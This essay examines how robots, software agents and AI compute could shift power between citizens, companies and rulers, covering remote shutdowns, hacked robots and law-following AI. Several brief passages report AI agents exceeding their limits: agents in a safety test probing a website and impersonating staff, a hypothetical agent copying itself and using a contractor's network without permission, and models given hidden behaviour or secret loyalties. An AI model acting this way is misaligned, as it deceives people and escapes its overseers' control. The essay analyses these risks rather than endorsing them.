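On the evening of 31 March 2026, at least 100 driverless taxis belonging to the Chinese company Baidu stopped in the middle of busy roads in Wuhan and could not move. Baidu had more than 1,000 there, according to Singh's *Robotaxi chaos in China as Baidu cars stall mid-traffic after system glitch*. The Chinese news site ifeng (2026) reported 80 to 100 stopped taxis and several rear-end collisions. One passenger spent nearly two hours stuck on an elevated road.

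Police blamed a system failure. According to ifeng, the cars lost contact with Baidu's cloud platform, which triggered a safety rule that made them stop where they were. This explanation is plausible but unconfirmed, because Baidu had not published the cause by September, according to FintecDaily (2026).

The fault stopped about a tenth of the fleet, but the next day Baidu suspended all its driverless taxis in the city. Service did not resume until August, and then only in some outlying districts. The suspension was sensible after an accident like this, but a company could also suspend its fleet on a government's orders.

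China may soon require self-driving cars to depend less on the cloud. A draft national standard, finished in June, would require a self-driving system to handle a lost connection itself instead of leaving it to remote staff. The standard is meant to improve road safety, but it would also let a car do more without its maker.

### What runs on the robot and what runs elsewhere

A robot has to control its fast movements with its own chips. Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* describes a humanoid with three neural networks. The slowest interprets the scene and sets goals. The second turns these goals into target positions for the joints 200 times a second. The third, with only 10 million parameters, keeps the robot balanced by issuing commands 1,000 times a second. A message to a data centre and back can easily take 20 milliseconds, long enough for 20 of those commands, and by then the robot might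 be falling over.

Planning can tolerate a delay, so it is easier to move to a server, but it can also run on the robot. Figure's earlier model ran entirely on the robot's chips, according to New Equipment Digest's *Helix*.

The company 1X has tried both onboard and remote software in its home humanoid, NEO. 1X's *Redwood AI* (2025) presents a model with 160 million parameters that runs on the robot about five times a second and controls walking, grasping and navigating a house. 1X wanted it to work in basements, gardens and homes with poor internet. For spoken commands, a language model running elsewhere interprets the request and sends the robot a string of numbers that represents the goal.

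In January, 1X (2026) described a much larger model for NEO, with 14 billion parameters. It generates a video of the robot doing the task, and a second model works out which movements would produce that video. Generating five seconds of video took 11 seconds on several processors in a server, and extracting the movements took another second. A model this size would need about 28 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, which a robot could store, so the main obstacle to running it on board is speed. 1X presented it as work in progress and planned to make it faster.

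Google sells its robot software in separate parts. In June 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) released its first model that could run on a robot without a data network. According to The Decoder, it took 250 milliseconds to go from seeing to acting and could fold clothes and unzip bags. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) introduced its successor, On-Device 2, and a planner called ER 2. The planner talks to people, breaks a job into steps and checks progress over several minutes. Google offers it through its online AI services, so a robot that relies on it needs a connection.

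Robot vacuum cleaners, by far the most common home robots, need the network least. The manufacturer eufy explains that navigation happens on the robot itself. Ecovacs' *Robot Vacuum Without Wi-Fi* lists what owners lose offline, including the app, remote scheduling and the ability to mark areas the robot should avoid.

| Robot or model | What runs on the robot | What runs elsewhere | What still works offline |
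|---|---|---|---|
| Figure's first Helix model | Everything needed to do a task | Training and updates | The skills it already has |
| NEO with Redwood | Walking, grasping and navigation | Understanding speech | Movement, but not spoken commands |
| NEO with the larger 1X model | Carrying out the movements | Working out what to do | Almost nothing new |
| A robot with Google's On-Device 2 and ER 2 | Movement and short tasks | Planning longer jobs | Short tasks |
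| Robot vacuum | Navigation and cleaning | App control and scheduling | Starting, cleaning and stopping |

A disconnected robot would therefore often still partly work. But understanding requests and planning long jobs can be done on remote computers, so the robot could lose those abilities, which are much of what would make a humanoid more useful than a vacuum cleaner.

Disconnecting a robot may also be harder than it sounds. 1X lists 5G among NEO's connections, along with Wi-Fi and Bluetooth, so switching off the home router would not be enough. Some owners will also want the company to have access because, according to iFixit, they can book a 1X employee to guide the robot through a chore it hasn't learned. The robot therefore has a built-in way for someone outside the house to direct it.

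### Machines disabled from afar

In spring 2022, Russian troops took 27 farm machines worth nearly $5 million from a John Deere dealer in occupied Melitopol, Ukraine, and moved some of them more than 700 miles to Chechnya. Fylyppov and Lister reported for CNN in *Russians plunder $5M farm vehicles from Ukraine* that the thieves could not use the machines because someone had locked them remotely. Farm Equipment, a trade magazine, attributed the lock to the dealership, not the manufacturer. The story came from one unnamed Ukrainian businessman, so its details are uncertain.

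In this case, a remote lock protected an owner from armed thieves, much as a citizen's shutdown key is supposed to. But a farmer who bought one of these combines might have had no control over the lock, and keeping a machine at home is a good defence against confiscation only if nobody else can disable it.

In March 2026 the US government told a court that the AI company Anthropic might disable its technology or change its model's behaviour during a war if the military crossed the company's "red lines", according to The News. In an appeals court filing the next month, Anthropic said it had no kill switch for models the Pentagon had deployed and could not see how the Pentagon was using them, according to Axios' *Anthropic* (2026). Associated Press' *Anthropic seeks to debunk Pentagon's claims about its control over AI technology* (2026) specified that this concerned classified military networks.

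According to AIChief, an Anthropic executive told a court that a contractor runs the company's model for the Pentagon on a system with no outside connection. Anthropic cannot send updates to it, and the Pentagon must approve and install any change. A powerful customer can therefore use a company's model without the company controlling it. A family with one robot probably couldn't get the same arrangement, because it has no contractor or secure network and very little bargaining power.

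Running a model on an isolated military network also removes a possible check on the customer. Musk could cut off Russian forces from Starlink because his company still ran the service. The developer of a model on an isolated network could refuse to supply the next version but could not withdraw the current one. An army has good reasons to want this protection from its suppliers, but it means a ruler needs the cooperation of one fewer company.

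### Security flaws in commercial robots

Someone might also take control of robots without the maker's help. On 2 December 2026, a group linked to the DEF CON hacker conference launched a public database of flaws in robots, drones and the AI software behind them. Modern Robotics' *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026) reports that, of the 1,134 flaws in the group's first analysis, attackers could exploit 897 over a network or from nearby, and only eight required touching the hardware. The group found confirmed fixes for about half of the flaws specific to robots (127 of 255), compared with 90% of those in AI software. These figures cover only disclosed flaws, so they do not measure what share of robots is vulnerable.

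Some flaws can affect a whole fleet. A researcher discovered that credentials from one Shark robot vacuum could control others, and demonstrated this on two he had bought. Over 24 hours, he saw about 674,000 vacuums send the kind of reply associated with the vulnerable feature, though there is no public evidence that criminals ever exploited the flaw. Central control made the flaw more dangerous, but it also let the manufacturer fix the problem quickly and completely in July, on its own servers, without owners having to do anything.

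Another researcher took full control of Unitree's G1 humanoid from within Bluetooth range, without a password. He argued that the attack could spread from one G1 to the next, but tested this on only two robots in one room. Unitree has since fixed its cloud service and released new software that reportedly blocks the attack. *From bits to atoms* (2026), a survey of robot safety, also cites recent evidence of weaknesses in the systems that deliver updates to consumer robots. Anyone who controlled such a system could do much of what the maker can do.

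A connection lets outsiders watch as well as give orders. *Los robots humanoides usados por las fuerzas de seguridad* (Piacente, 2026) describes an earlier security audit of the G1, a humanoid robot that some police departments already use. The audit found that the robot sent information about its condition to outside servers every five minutes without notifying its operator. A ruler with access to data like this could learn which households had switched off their robots, and could learn much more from the robots' cameras and microphones.

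### Owning the body and licensing the software

Mulligan points out in *Licenses and the Property/Contract Interface* that the licences Sammartino complains about come with nearly everything that contains software. They can limit what the buyer may do with the software, and they often let the company change or end the services behind it.

Aaron Perzanowski and Jason Schultz use books to illustrate the effect in *The End of Ownership*. Amazon can delete a book from your Kindle, whereas a bookseller cannot enter your house to take back a paperback. In 2009, Amazon deleted copies of Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four* after finding that their seller had no rights to the book, and it refunded the buyers. A company with a similar link to a robot could remove a skill or add a restriction.

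Kreiczer-Levy (2023), in *Reclaiming Feudalism for the Technological Era*, argues that traditional property law deals badly with robots because their makers keep some control after the sale. She wants the law to balance that control against users' rights, and proposes two models, one based on connection and the other on competition. The comparison with feudalism fits quite well, since a feudal lord and his tenant could both have rights in the same land.

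A buyer's control also depends on the robot's design. In *Open Robotics*, Calo (2011) called a robot closed if it has a set function, runs only its maker's software and does not let the buyer alter its hardware. An open robot has no set function, can run other people's software and has parts that owners can change. Most robots are somewhere in between. Figure's humanoids are fairly closed by this definition because, as VIPS notes, Helix is proprietary and closely tied to Figure's hardware.

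Calo's cautionary example was AIBO, Sony's robot dog. Owners bypassed Sony's controls to share programs that taught their dogs new behaviour, and in 2001 Sony demanded that a fan website take the code down. After a backlash, Sony released a programming kit for non-commercial use. Customers can therefore sometimes make a company open up a product, at least when the product is a toy and the company wants to keep them happy.

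But if the owner of an open robot installs someone else's program and the robot hurts a neighbour, the neighbour may sue the manufacturer. Calo feared that this risk would push companies towards closed robots, so he proposed that Congress protect makers of open robots from lawsuits over what buyers do with them, much as it protects gun makers. He wanted to encourage innovation, but the proposal would also help to limit rulers. However, it would leave injured people with fewer ways to get compensation.

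### Running open software at home

One reply to these objections is that owners could run open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download. NVIDIA describes a demonstration in which a two-armed Franka robot ran one such model, GR00T N1.6, entirely on board. The owner of such a robot could disconnect it from the internet, and the developer could not then withdraw or change that copy.

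Publishing the model for anyone to download is a strong answer to the problem of cloud hosting but a weaker one to the problem of copying. A million people who download the same file also get the same hidden flaws. Independent researchers can test a published model much more freely than a secret one, but they cannot work out from its billions of numbers what it would do in every situation. The developer could also have planted hidden behavior in the model before publishing it.

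Local models may also be less capable. The 1X model that needed a server is almost 90 times as large as the one that runs on NEO. An owner who only wants to refuse a ruler's request doesn't need a more capable robot, because refusing takes no skill. But lower capability would be a serious disadvantage if citizens' robots had to resist government robots that could use large data centres.

NVIDIA makes GR00T and the chips used in the Franka demonstration and NEO. If those chips ran only software that NVIDIA or the robot's maker had approved, owners could download an unapproved model but not run it.

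### Who approves an update

Owners could also get a say over updates, as the Pentagon has on its classified networks. A version for households might work like this:

1. The developer signs a new version of the software.
2. Independent laboratories test it and add their signatures if they find nothing wrong.
3. The owner approves it with a key that nobody else holds.
4. The robot installs the update only if all the signatures are genuine, and keeps the old version in case the owner wants it back.

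The owner's approval is probably the weakest safeguard. Most people accept updates to their phones without reading about them, and would have little way to judge a robot's new model even if they tried. Suppose 90% of the ten million households approve everything. A harmful update would then reach nine million robots, 90 times as many as the ruler in the example needs. The laboratories would provide more protection, as long as the ruler could not pressure them too.

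Releasing updates gradually would help against accidents. If only one robot in a hundred received a new version in its first week, a fault that made robots stop would affect at most 100,000 of the ten million. But a hidden loyalty could stay inactive until every robot had the update.

An owner who refuses updates because she distrusts the company also keeps any security flaws that the updates would have fixed. Developers could reduce this problem by releasing security fixes separately from changes to the robot's behaviour, though owners would need someone to check that the fixes contained nothing else.

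### The right to repair

Right-to-repair laws make companies give owners and independent mechanics the parts, tools and information they need to fix a product. Colorado passed one for farm equipment in 2023. A similar law for robots could let an owner replace a locked circuit board or remove a part that sends data to the maker. It would also create a profession of independent robot mechanics, who might notice a suspicious component long before most owners would.

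A right to repair a robot's body may not include a right to change the model that controls it. Even a complete set of manuals and spare parts would be of limited use if a replacement board still needed the company's server.

Repair tools can also help thieves. If any mechanic could have unlocked the combines stolen from Melitopol, the soldiers in Chechnya could have found one to do it. Makers could require proof of ownership before unlocking a machine, but someone would have to keep the ownership records, and a government could change them. Designers would have to decide whether theft or government control was the greater danger.

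### Several software suppliers

If robots ran models from many companies, no single fault or update would reach them all. If ten independent companies each provided the software for 8 million of a country's 80 million robots, a fault at one company would stop a tenth of the robots.

This protects less well against a ruler who needs only some of the robots. With *k* equal suppliers, a ruler who needs *R* of *N* robots must win over

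*kR*/*N*

of them, rounded up. To get 40 million robots he would need five of the ten suppliers, but to get the 2 million he needs to police the country he would need only one. Proportional withdrawal has the same weakness. It is worse here because he has to put pressure on one company instead of 2 million owners. The other 72 million robots would stay out of his hands, which helps only if he needs their work or if their owners can use them to resist.

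Ten robot brands may also rely on fewer than ten independent models. 1X notes that many robot models, including Helix and GR00T, start from a model already trained on pictures and text. Two suppliers could start from the same one. Google's software already runs robots from several manufacturers, including Apptronik and Franka. A hidden weakness in a widely used model could therefore affect robots sold by competing companies.

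The technology that lets one model run on many robot bodies could also make it easier for owners to change suppliers. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* can adapt to a new robot with fewer than 200 examples, which Parada says takes a few hours. An owner who distrusted a supplier might then keep the robot and switch to another supplier's software, if the robot's maker allowed it or the law required the maker to. But in July 2026, Google was offering the models that control a robot's movement only to early-access partners, so households could not yet choose them.

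## Do unlimited software agents make robots unimportant?

Much of what AI does requires no robot. An AI agent pursues a goal through many steps, such as searching the web, writing programs and sending messages. It can start sub-agents, which are additional copies of an AI model that each do part of the task. A rule giving everyone one robot would not limit how many sub-agents anyone could run. If agents without bodies can do most of what makes people powerful, citizens with one robot each may have little leverage over a ruler with a million agents.

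### What agents can do without a body

In *AI Agents and Democratic Resilience*, Lazar and Cuéllar (2025) consider the possibility that agents will soon do anything with a computer that a competent person can, but much faster and in large numbers at once. Agents were still unreliable when the paper was written, and some of that unreliability remains. In November 2026, Epoch AI tested six models, including the two that led its index of capabilities, on tasks from its own work (*Our latest work*). None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

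An agent can make money without replacing a whole employee. In a survey described in Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, one in five American workers said AI now does work they once gave to a colleague or contractor. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that a programmer might charge $50 to $100 for an hour of debugging that GPT-5 could do for $1 to $10.

Agents can also attack computers and deceive people. In October 2026, agents in another company's safety test probed Epoch's website for weaknesses and impersonated its staff, but did not reach any private data.

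Persuasion may be harder. In *Agentic Inequality*, Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues (2025) worry that large groups of agents could flood public consultations or write propaganda for each individual voter. Lazar and Cuéllar are more cautious, pointing out that it is very difficult to change how people vote and that fake content had done little to democracies by 2025. They add that a tool that helps one side in an election will usually help the other side in the next. This is reassuring only if there is a next election and both sides can afford the tool.

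An agent can hire people for jobs that need hands. Their ability to refuse, the old check on rulers, works only if they understand what they are doing. In 2017 two women smeared a nerve agent on the face of Kim Jong-nam, the half-brother of North Korea's leader, at Kuala Lumpur airport. Both said they thought it was a prank for a video show. A software agent could divide a job among hundreds of strangers so that no single task looked suspicious.

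Some coercion needs almost no physical labour. When lorry drivers blockaded the centre of Ottawa in February 2022, the Canadian government used emergency powers to have banks freeze more than 200 accounts. But police still had to clear the streets, so the software that froze the accounts made their job easier without replacing them.

### Ten thousand agents on one problem

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how a swarm of the company's agents proved that the equations for fluid flow can break down, with speeds that grow without limit. The proof settled a question that had been open for about 90 years. The group that found it had roughly 10,000 agents working at once and took about 88 hours, 2.7 million messages and 130 billion tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write.

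OpenAI executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). The software developer Simon Willison calculated that the 300 billion tokens OpenAI used on all the problems it tried would cost $15 million at the public price of its GPT-6 Astra model. At that price, the fluid-flow proof alone would cost about $6.5 million, or nearly 80 years' income for a typical American household. A household could not have bought the same result, because OpenAI used a stronger, unreleased model.

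OpenAI could also direct all these agents towards one goal. It started them on several famous problems and gave different groups different approaches. When nearly 100 agents solved a related problem in about 50 hours, OpenAI moved agents from the other problems to fluid flow and passed the most useful ideas from group to group. If ten thousand citizens had each controlled one agent, they would have had to agree to coordinate them this way.

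Mathematics is unusually well suited to large numbers of agents because a computer can check their proofs, so they can discard ideas that fail. Nobody can check a plan to seize a country that way before trying it. Adding more agents may also help less and less, since some steps have to wait for others. Epoch argued in July that this could slow AI research even with millions of virtual researchers. A ruler with a thousand times as many agents as his opponents would therefore be less than a thousand times as powerful, but he could still have a large advantage.

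### Availability, quality and quantity

Sharp and colleagues divide inequality in access to agents into three parts. Availability is whether someone can use an agent at all. Quality covers how intelligent, fast and reliable the agent is, how it tends to behave and which tools it can use. Quantity is how many agents someone can run. These advantages multiply, because someone with many excellent agents can do things a person with one poor agent cannot attempt. Users' skill also matters, so people with identical agents may get very different results.

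Market competition should help most by making agents widely available. Sharp and colleagues expect companies to sell basic agents cheaply to almost everyone, and they think falling costs could make these agents good enough for many purposes. But they also expect companies to charge extra for better agents and to price large swarms at more than individuals can afford. OpenAI's *The Participation Economy* similarly warns that if only the largest institutions can afford the most capable agents, those institutions' existing advantages could grow.

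The gap in quality is smaller for people who can run open-weight models. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts these models six to seven months behind the best closed ones at attacking and defending computers. A citizen with an open-weight model is far better off than one with no model, but might still be unable to keep out an attacker who has the best closed model.

A government could try to make agents more equal, but Sharp and colleagues see problems with the obvious methods. A cap on agents' power could hold back innovation. Forcing companies to share their computers could take resources from large projects that would benefit many people. If the government chose one company to supply everyone, that company could become hard to replace.

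### A representative for every citizen

Kulveit (2025), in *Individual AI representatives don't solve Gradual Disempowerement*, imagines that everyone has an AI representative that faithfully serves them. He thinks this would help, but not enough, because companies and states would surely get representatives too, and they could pay for much more computing.

He compares this with suing a large company. The company already has better lawyers than you, but its lawyers are people, and you can sometimes outwit them. A cheap AI model would have much less chance against an expensive one that the company could run for as long as it liked.

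Sharp and colleagues cite experiments that support Kulveit, in which a stronger agent acting for a seller consistently got better deals from a weaker one acting for a buyer. But he admits that nobody has a good theory of how much such differences matter. They probably matter most in open-ended bargaining. If a tenancy agreement clearly requires the landlord to return the deposit, the tenant's cheap agent can point to the clause, and the landlord's better one can do little about it as long as the judge is fair.

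Kulveit's other argument would apply even if everyone's agents were equally good. A company's agents can share information and work towards one goal, while citizens' agents serve people who want different things. This is the coordination problem in Borretti's formula again. But agents might also make it easier to solve, for example by finding a million people who would refuse the same order and telling each of them that the others would too.

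Kulveit concludes that people also need something like a state that serves its citizens. This is a sensible answer to powerful companies, but it doesn't help people whose ruler has already taken over the state.

*One Person, One Bot* (Lavi, 2025) proposes giving each citizen an agent that votes on every proposed law according to that citizen's views. A rich person could run a million other agents but would still have only one vote. But those other agents could try to influence everyone else's voting agents, and a company that supplied most of the voting agents might sway them all at once. Lavi worries most that leaders would have to set up the system and then give up their own power, which makes the idea almost paradoxical.

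### Why agents are hard to count

If a country rationed software agents as it might ration robots, at ten per citizen, officials would first have to decide what counts as one agent. In a story from *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026), someone lets an AI agent improve a slow internet connection. The agent starts seventeen copies of itself and gets help from other companies' models, and the group uses a defence contractor's network without permission. When the FBI arrives three months later, some of the agents no longer exist and nobody can tell which one was responsible.

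The original agent and its copies might count as one agent, because they started out identical and worked for the same person, or as eighteen, because each had its own task and memory. Models from several companies can work together so closely that it is unclear where one agent ends and another begins. An agent may also remain the same agent while its owner replaces its model, instructions and memories one by one. Outsiders can't settle these questions by inspecting the models' weights.

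A citizen could also get around the ration without hiding anything, because one agent that runs ten times as fast can do roughly the work of ten, and an agent can do ten jobs one after another.

But no agent can run without compute, the capacity to train and run AI models, which depends on chips and electricity. Arbel and colleagues propose using this dependence to make agents legally accountable through "A-corps", companies that people own and AI agents run. A public register would list the owners, and the law would recognise an A-corp's actions only if they carried its digital certificate. Agents would have good reason to protect their A-corp's money and compute, so they would share control only with agents that had the same goals. The law could then punish or reward the A-corp without counting the agents inside it.

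The register is meant to assign blame, but a government could use a similar one to limit how much compute each owner controlled. This would be more practical than counting agents, although rich people could still register A-corps in the names of relatives or employees.

### When does withdrawing robots hurt?

Even if nobody can count software agents, robots could still matter if the agents need them. Economists often describe how well one input can replace another with a constant elasticity of substitution (CES) formula. With numbers chosen only for illustration, it might be

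Y = (0.5Rᵖ + 0.5Sᵖ)^(1/*p*)

where *Y* is output, *R* is the amount of work robots do, *S* is the amount software does, and *p* sets how easily one can replace the other. Suppose *R* is 1 and *S* is 100.

If *p* is −1, the two are complements, meaning that each is of little use without the other. The bracket comes to 0.5 + 0.005 = 0.505, so output is 1/0.505, or about 1.98, compared with zero if there were no robots. If each input earns what one more unit of it would add to output, robots earn 0.5/0.505 of all income, or 99%.

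If *p* is 0.5, software can replace robots fairly well. The bracket is 0.5 + 5 = 5.5, and output is 5.5², or 30.25. Robots' share of income is 0.5/5.5, about 9%. Without robots, output is 5², or 25, so withdrawing every robot reduces output by only 17%.

If software grows another hundredfold, to 10,000, output in the first case rises by just 1%, and robots are as necessary as ever. In the second case output rises 84-fold, and withdrawing all the robots reduces it by only 2%. Scarce robots therefore give their owners leverage only while software cannot replace them.

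Even in the first case, a high income would not guarantee robot owners much power. If a tenth of them refused to cooperate, output would fall by about a tenth, which a ruler might tolerate. Software would be as essential as robots, and a company or ruler that controlled all of it could stop the economy with a single order, while robot owners would have to persuade one another first. *R* also includes people's physical work, so a ruler who could hire or force people to do the robots' jobs would lose less when the robots stopped.

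### Which case fits the real economy?

The elasticity of substitution, 1/(1 − *p*), measures how easily one input replaces another. The inputs are complements if it is below 1 and substitutes if it is above 1. Epoch AI looked for plausible values while estimating what would happen if AI automated all remote work, meaning work people can do entirely by computer from home. The table applies some of those values to the example with *R* = 1 and *S* = 100.

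| *p* | Elasticity | Robots' share of income | Output lost without robots | Basis for the elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.5 | 99% | 100% | How readily people replace food with other goods |
| 0.5 | 2 | 9% | 17% | Within the usual range of estimates for skilled and unskilled workers |
| 0.75 | 4 | 3% | 4% | The same estimates, corrected for studies that went unpublished |
| 0.9 | 10 | under 2% | under 2% | Epoch's optimistic scenario |

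Epoch considers the first row too pessimistic, partly because of what happened in the Covid pandemic. About a third of American workers moved to remote work, but output fell by only 9.2% between the end of 2019 and the second quarter of 2020. Epoch takes this as a sign that remote work can often replace in-person work. It estimates that increasing the number of remote workers 100- to 1,000-fold with AI would double American output if the elasticity were 0.5, and raise it more than tenfold if the elasticity were 10.

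However, the pandemic is weak evidence about withdrawing robots. Nurses, farm workers and delivery drivers kept working in person, so nobody learned how well the economy would do without them. Epoch suggests another possible reason the fall was small: many of the jobs people took home had never really required an office. The other estimates describe small changes in the mix of workers, when employers can make the easiest replacements first, so they are also weak evidence about what happens when software grows a hundredfold and only the hardest physical tasks remain.

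Kording and Marinescu (2025) argue in *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work* that physical work and intelligence are complements. Better teaching materials are of limited use without a teacher and a classroom, and the best recipe still needs a cook. Kording told Penn Today that until people live in cyberspace, "we kind of need actual stuff". As intelligence becomes cheap, each additional unit adds less to output, until physical work becomes the limit.

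They support this with the history of computers, which became vastly cheaper but added only moderately to growth. But their main estimate of the elasticity comes from how well machines replace workers in manufacturing, so it is no more direct than Epoch's. Jones and Tonetti, who model the effects of automation on growth, also treat tasks as complements.

Both sides could be right about different kinds of work. Software can already replace much of the physical work in banking, shopping and office meetings, but growing food, repairing power lines and arresting people still require people or robots. A ruler who wanted to keep a country fed and under control would probably be closer to the first row of the table than the last. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* forecasts that the physical parts of scientific research will advance more slowly than the digital parts, which suggests that physical work will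 limit what software can do for some time.

This could change if companies turned more physical tasks into digital ones, as when video calls replaced many business trips. Software could also weaken robot owners by helping a ruler design factories that make more robots.

### Does the scarcity move to chips?

If software made robots unimportant, power might depend on the chips that run that software. Chips, like robots, are rival goods. They were scarce enough in early 2026 that rental prices rose by about 30%, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

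But the supply is growing quickly. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of new AI chips has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. The capacity to run agents grew even faster, 4.6-fold in a year, because newer chips are better suited to running them. A company that already had all the chips it was allowed could therefore run many more agents by replacing old chips with new ones.

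Ownership of AI compute is far more concentrated than ownership of robots. Epoch AI found that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's supply at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Compute is also unevenly distributed between countries. Huawei's large data centre in Inner Mongolia has about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

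The companies that use the chips often rent them from other companies. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of theirs, and Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI was using the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, at the end of 2025. The five AI developers with the most compute together probably used less than half of the world's total.

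This could change within a few years. In Epoch's illustration, OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20% of the world's compute and quadruple their compute each year while the world total triples, so they have about 80% after five years. In November 2026, Epoch reported that Anthropic's spending on compute was growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. The illustration may still be too simple. Spending on AI chips and data centres was approaching $1 trillion a year, and Epoch doubts it can keep growing this fast unless AI greatly speeds up the economy.

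Electricity is also scarce, but it is less suitable for rationing. AI compute uses tens of gigawatts worldwide, about as much as New York state, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. A government could limit how much power a data centre receives, but a company with more efficient chips would get more agents from the same supply.

### Sharing compute

In 2024 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, suggested "universal basic compute" as an alternative to a universal basic income. Everyone would get a share of a future AI model's computing power, which they could use, sell or donate. Sharp and colleagues discuss a related idea, "universal basic agency", which would entitle every citizen to a certain level of help from AI agents. The government could run a public agent or pay for private ones, and the law could require each agent to act only in its user's interest.

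An equal share would still be small. In 2025 OpenAI ran its models on the equivalent of about 480,000 H100s. Epoch estimated that these could do the work of around 7 million people on tasks AI could then manage, with a range from 400,000 to 300 million. At the central estimate, all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025, equivalent to 20 million H100s, could do the work of about 290 million people. Divided equally among the world's 8.2 billion people, that is about 17 minutes of work each per eight-hour day. This figure is rough, since Epoch's range implies anywhere from one minute to about 12 hours. The share has probably grown several-fold since.

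Seventeen minutes of a digital worker's time a day could help someone fill in forms or check a contract. One person's share would not match a large company's swarm, but a million citizens who pooled their shares could run about 35,000 digital workers. Pooling, like a strike, would depend on people's ability to organise.

Altman's version would let people sell their share of compute, and many poor people probably would. Buyers could then accumulate it, much as Russian businessmen accumulated privatisation vouchers. A ban on sales would prevent this, but people with no use for their compute would get nothing from it.

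As with robots, a one-time handout of chips would not be enough. The world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025. If it kept tripling every year, and a government gave its citizens every existing chip but let companies keep the new ones, the citizens would have a third of the total after one year and a ninth after two.

Governments would also have to know where the chips are. That may be harder than *Introducing Plan A* suggests, since Epoch has found a pattern in trade data consistent with smugglers moving more than $3 billion worth of chips into China through Malaysia.

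### How easily could a ruler seize the chips?

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has described advanced AI as "a country of geniuses in a data center". *All Watched Over* asks whether the AI itself or the company that owns the data centre would rule this country. A government with soldiers outside the data centre might also rule it.

At the end of 2025, one Anthropic campus in Indiana and two xAI data centres in Memphis together had computing power equal to just over a million H100 chips, about a fifteenth of the estimated world total in operation. To take the same share of the ten million household robots in the earlier example, soldiers would have to visit about 650,000 homes. Epoch AI finds that the record for computing power at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

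A ruler might not need soldiers to take away his opponents' compute. If citizens' shares of compute were entitlements to use a company's data centre, he could order the company to cut his opponents off. He couldn't give that order to a data centre abroad, but citizens who used one would depend on a foreign company and its government.

Large sites have some advantages for people who want to restrain a ruler. Inspectors can watch a few buildings more easily than millions of homes, and a power company can cut off a data centre that has no generators of its own. But the ruler could take over the power company or install generators.

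Keeping the chips in people's homes would make them much harder to seize, but advanced AI chips cost tens of thousands of dollars each. By Epoch's figures for OpenAI, running the equivalent of one H100 also takes almost as much electricity as an average American home uses. A cheaper compromise would be to spread the chips among several hundred small data centres controlled by cities, universities and trade unions. A ruler would then have to capture many more sites than today, though still far fewer than 650,000.

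## Can the distribution of power be designed?

Many limits on power arose without design, because rulers needed people who could refuse to cooperate. A soldier could refuse to shoot, and a clerk could quietly set aside an order he found repugnant. If machines take over these jobs, any new limits will exist only if people deliberately build them. The case for doing so holds whether or not robots are scarce.

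Fisher lists about 30 unwritten restraints that automation could remove. Some are familiar, such as workers quitting and soldiers disobeying, but others are easier to overlook. Large conspiracies tend to leak. Tyrants choose followers for loyalty over ability, so their governments work badly. People who change jobs take knowledge with them, which makes it hard for one company to stay far ahead. Slow change also gives people time to see what a government is doing and react. If AI made society change ten times as fast, Fisher notes, a four-year presidential term would be like 40 years under one president.

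Chinese officials have used one of these restraints, the state's need for them, to resist automated monitoring. According to *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!*, a system called Zero Trust compared records from more than 150 government databases and flagged 8,700 officials for embezzlement and nepotism. Local governments began rolling it back in 2019 under pressure from the officials it monitored.

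Rozenshtein (2025), in *The Unitary Artificial Executive*, applies the argument to the American presidency. No president can really supervise nearly three million employees. Harry Truman predicted that Dwight Eisenhower would sit in the Oval Office giving orders and find that nothing happened. But officials could train an AI model on a president's speeches and orders, then use it to check every government memo against what the president would probably want. Rozenshtein thinks this is possible with today's technology, or will be within a few years.

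Vitalik Buterin made a broader version of the argument in his December 2025 essay *Balance of power*. In his account, no organisation could grow without limit in the past because large organisations were hard to run and their knowledge leaked to rivals. He argues that automation makes them easier to run, and that proprietary software reduces the leaks because millions of people can use a product without being able to change or control it.

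These writers may overstate how much the unwritten restraints achieved on their own. Louis XIV needed hundreds of thousands of soldiers but did not have to share power with them. Soldiers and workers who did win rights often had unions, parties and elected assemblies, which people had created deliberately. Fisher would reply that written limits depend on the unwritten ones, so a constitution that works when human soldiers carry out orders might fail when robots do.

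### Replacing dependence with rules

A strong group may treat a weaker one decently because it needs something from the weaker group or because rules force it to. Giving citizens robots, shares or compute is an attempt to restore the first reason, while most other designs rely on the second. Rules usually need enforcers, which is a problem if a ruler commands all of them. Robots might help, because a developer could build a rule into a robot and let outsiders check that it is there, whereas nobody can inspect a soldier's conscience. For now this is mostly a hope, because nobody can yet reliably inspect an AI model's motives either.

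### AI that refuses unlawful orders

The best-developed rule of this kind comes from *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025), which proposes that AI agents refuse to break the law even when breaking it would benefit the person they work for. The idea comes from the law on employees and other human agents. As *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) explains, that law assumes that agents keep their own duty to obey the law, so an employer cannot simply profit from crimes committed on its behalf. *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan, 2025) adds that governments should verify that AI agents obey the law before giving them any official power.

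This rule would give the law priority, fixing the flaw in Forethought's scenario of robots trained to obey both the law and the head of state. Forethought recommends the rule but doesn't think it is enough. Some steps towards a coup, such as giving a model a secret loyalty, may be legal, so developers would need to prohibit them separately. Forethought also wants AI systems to alert independent people when someone asks for help with a coup, which would partly replace human whistleblowers.

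The proposal was written for agents that do a person's work at a computer, according to LawAI's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*. A robot would also have to judge what was happening around it, such as whether a crowd was attacking a building or sheltering in it.

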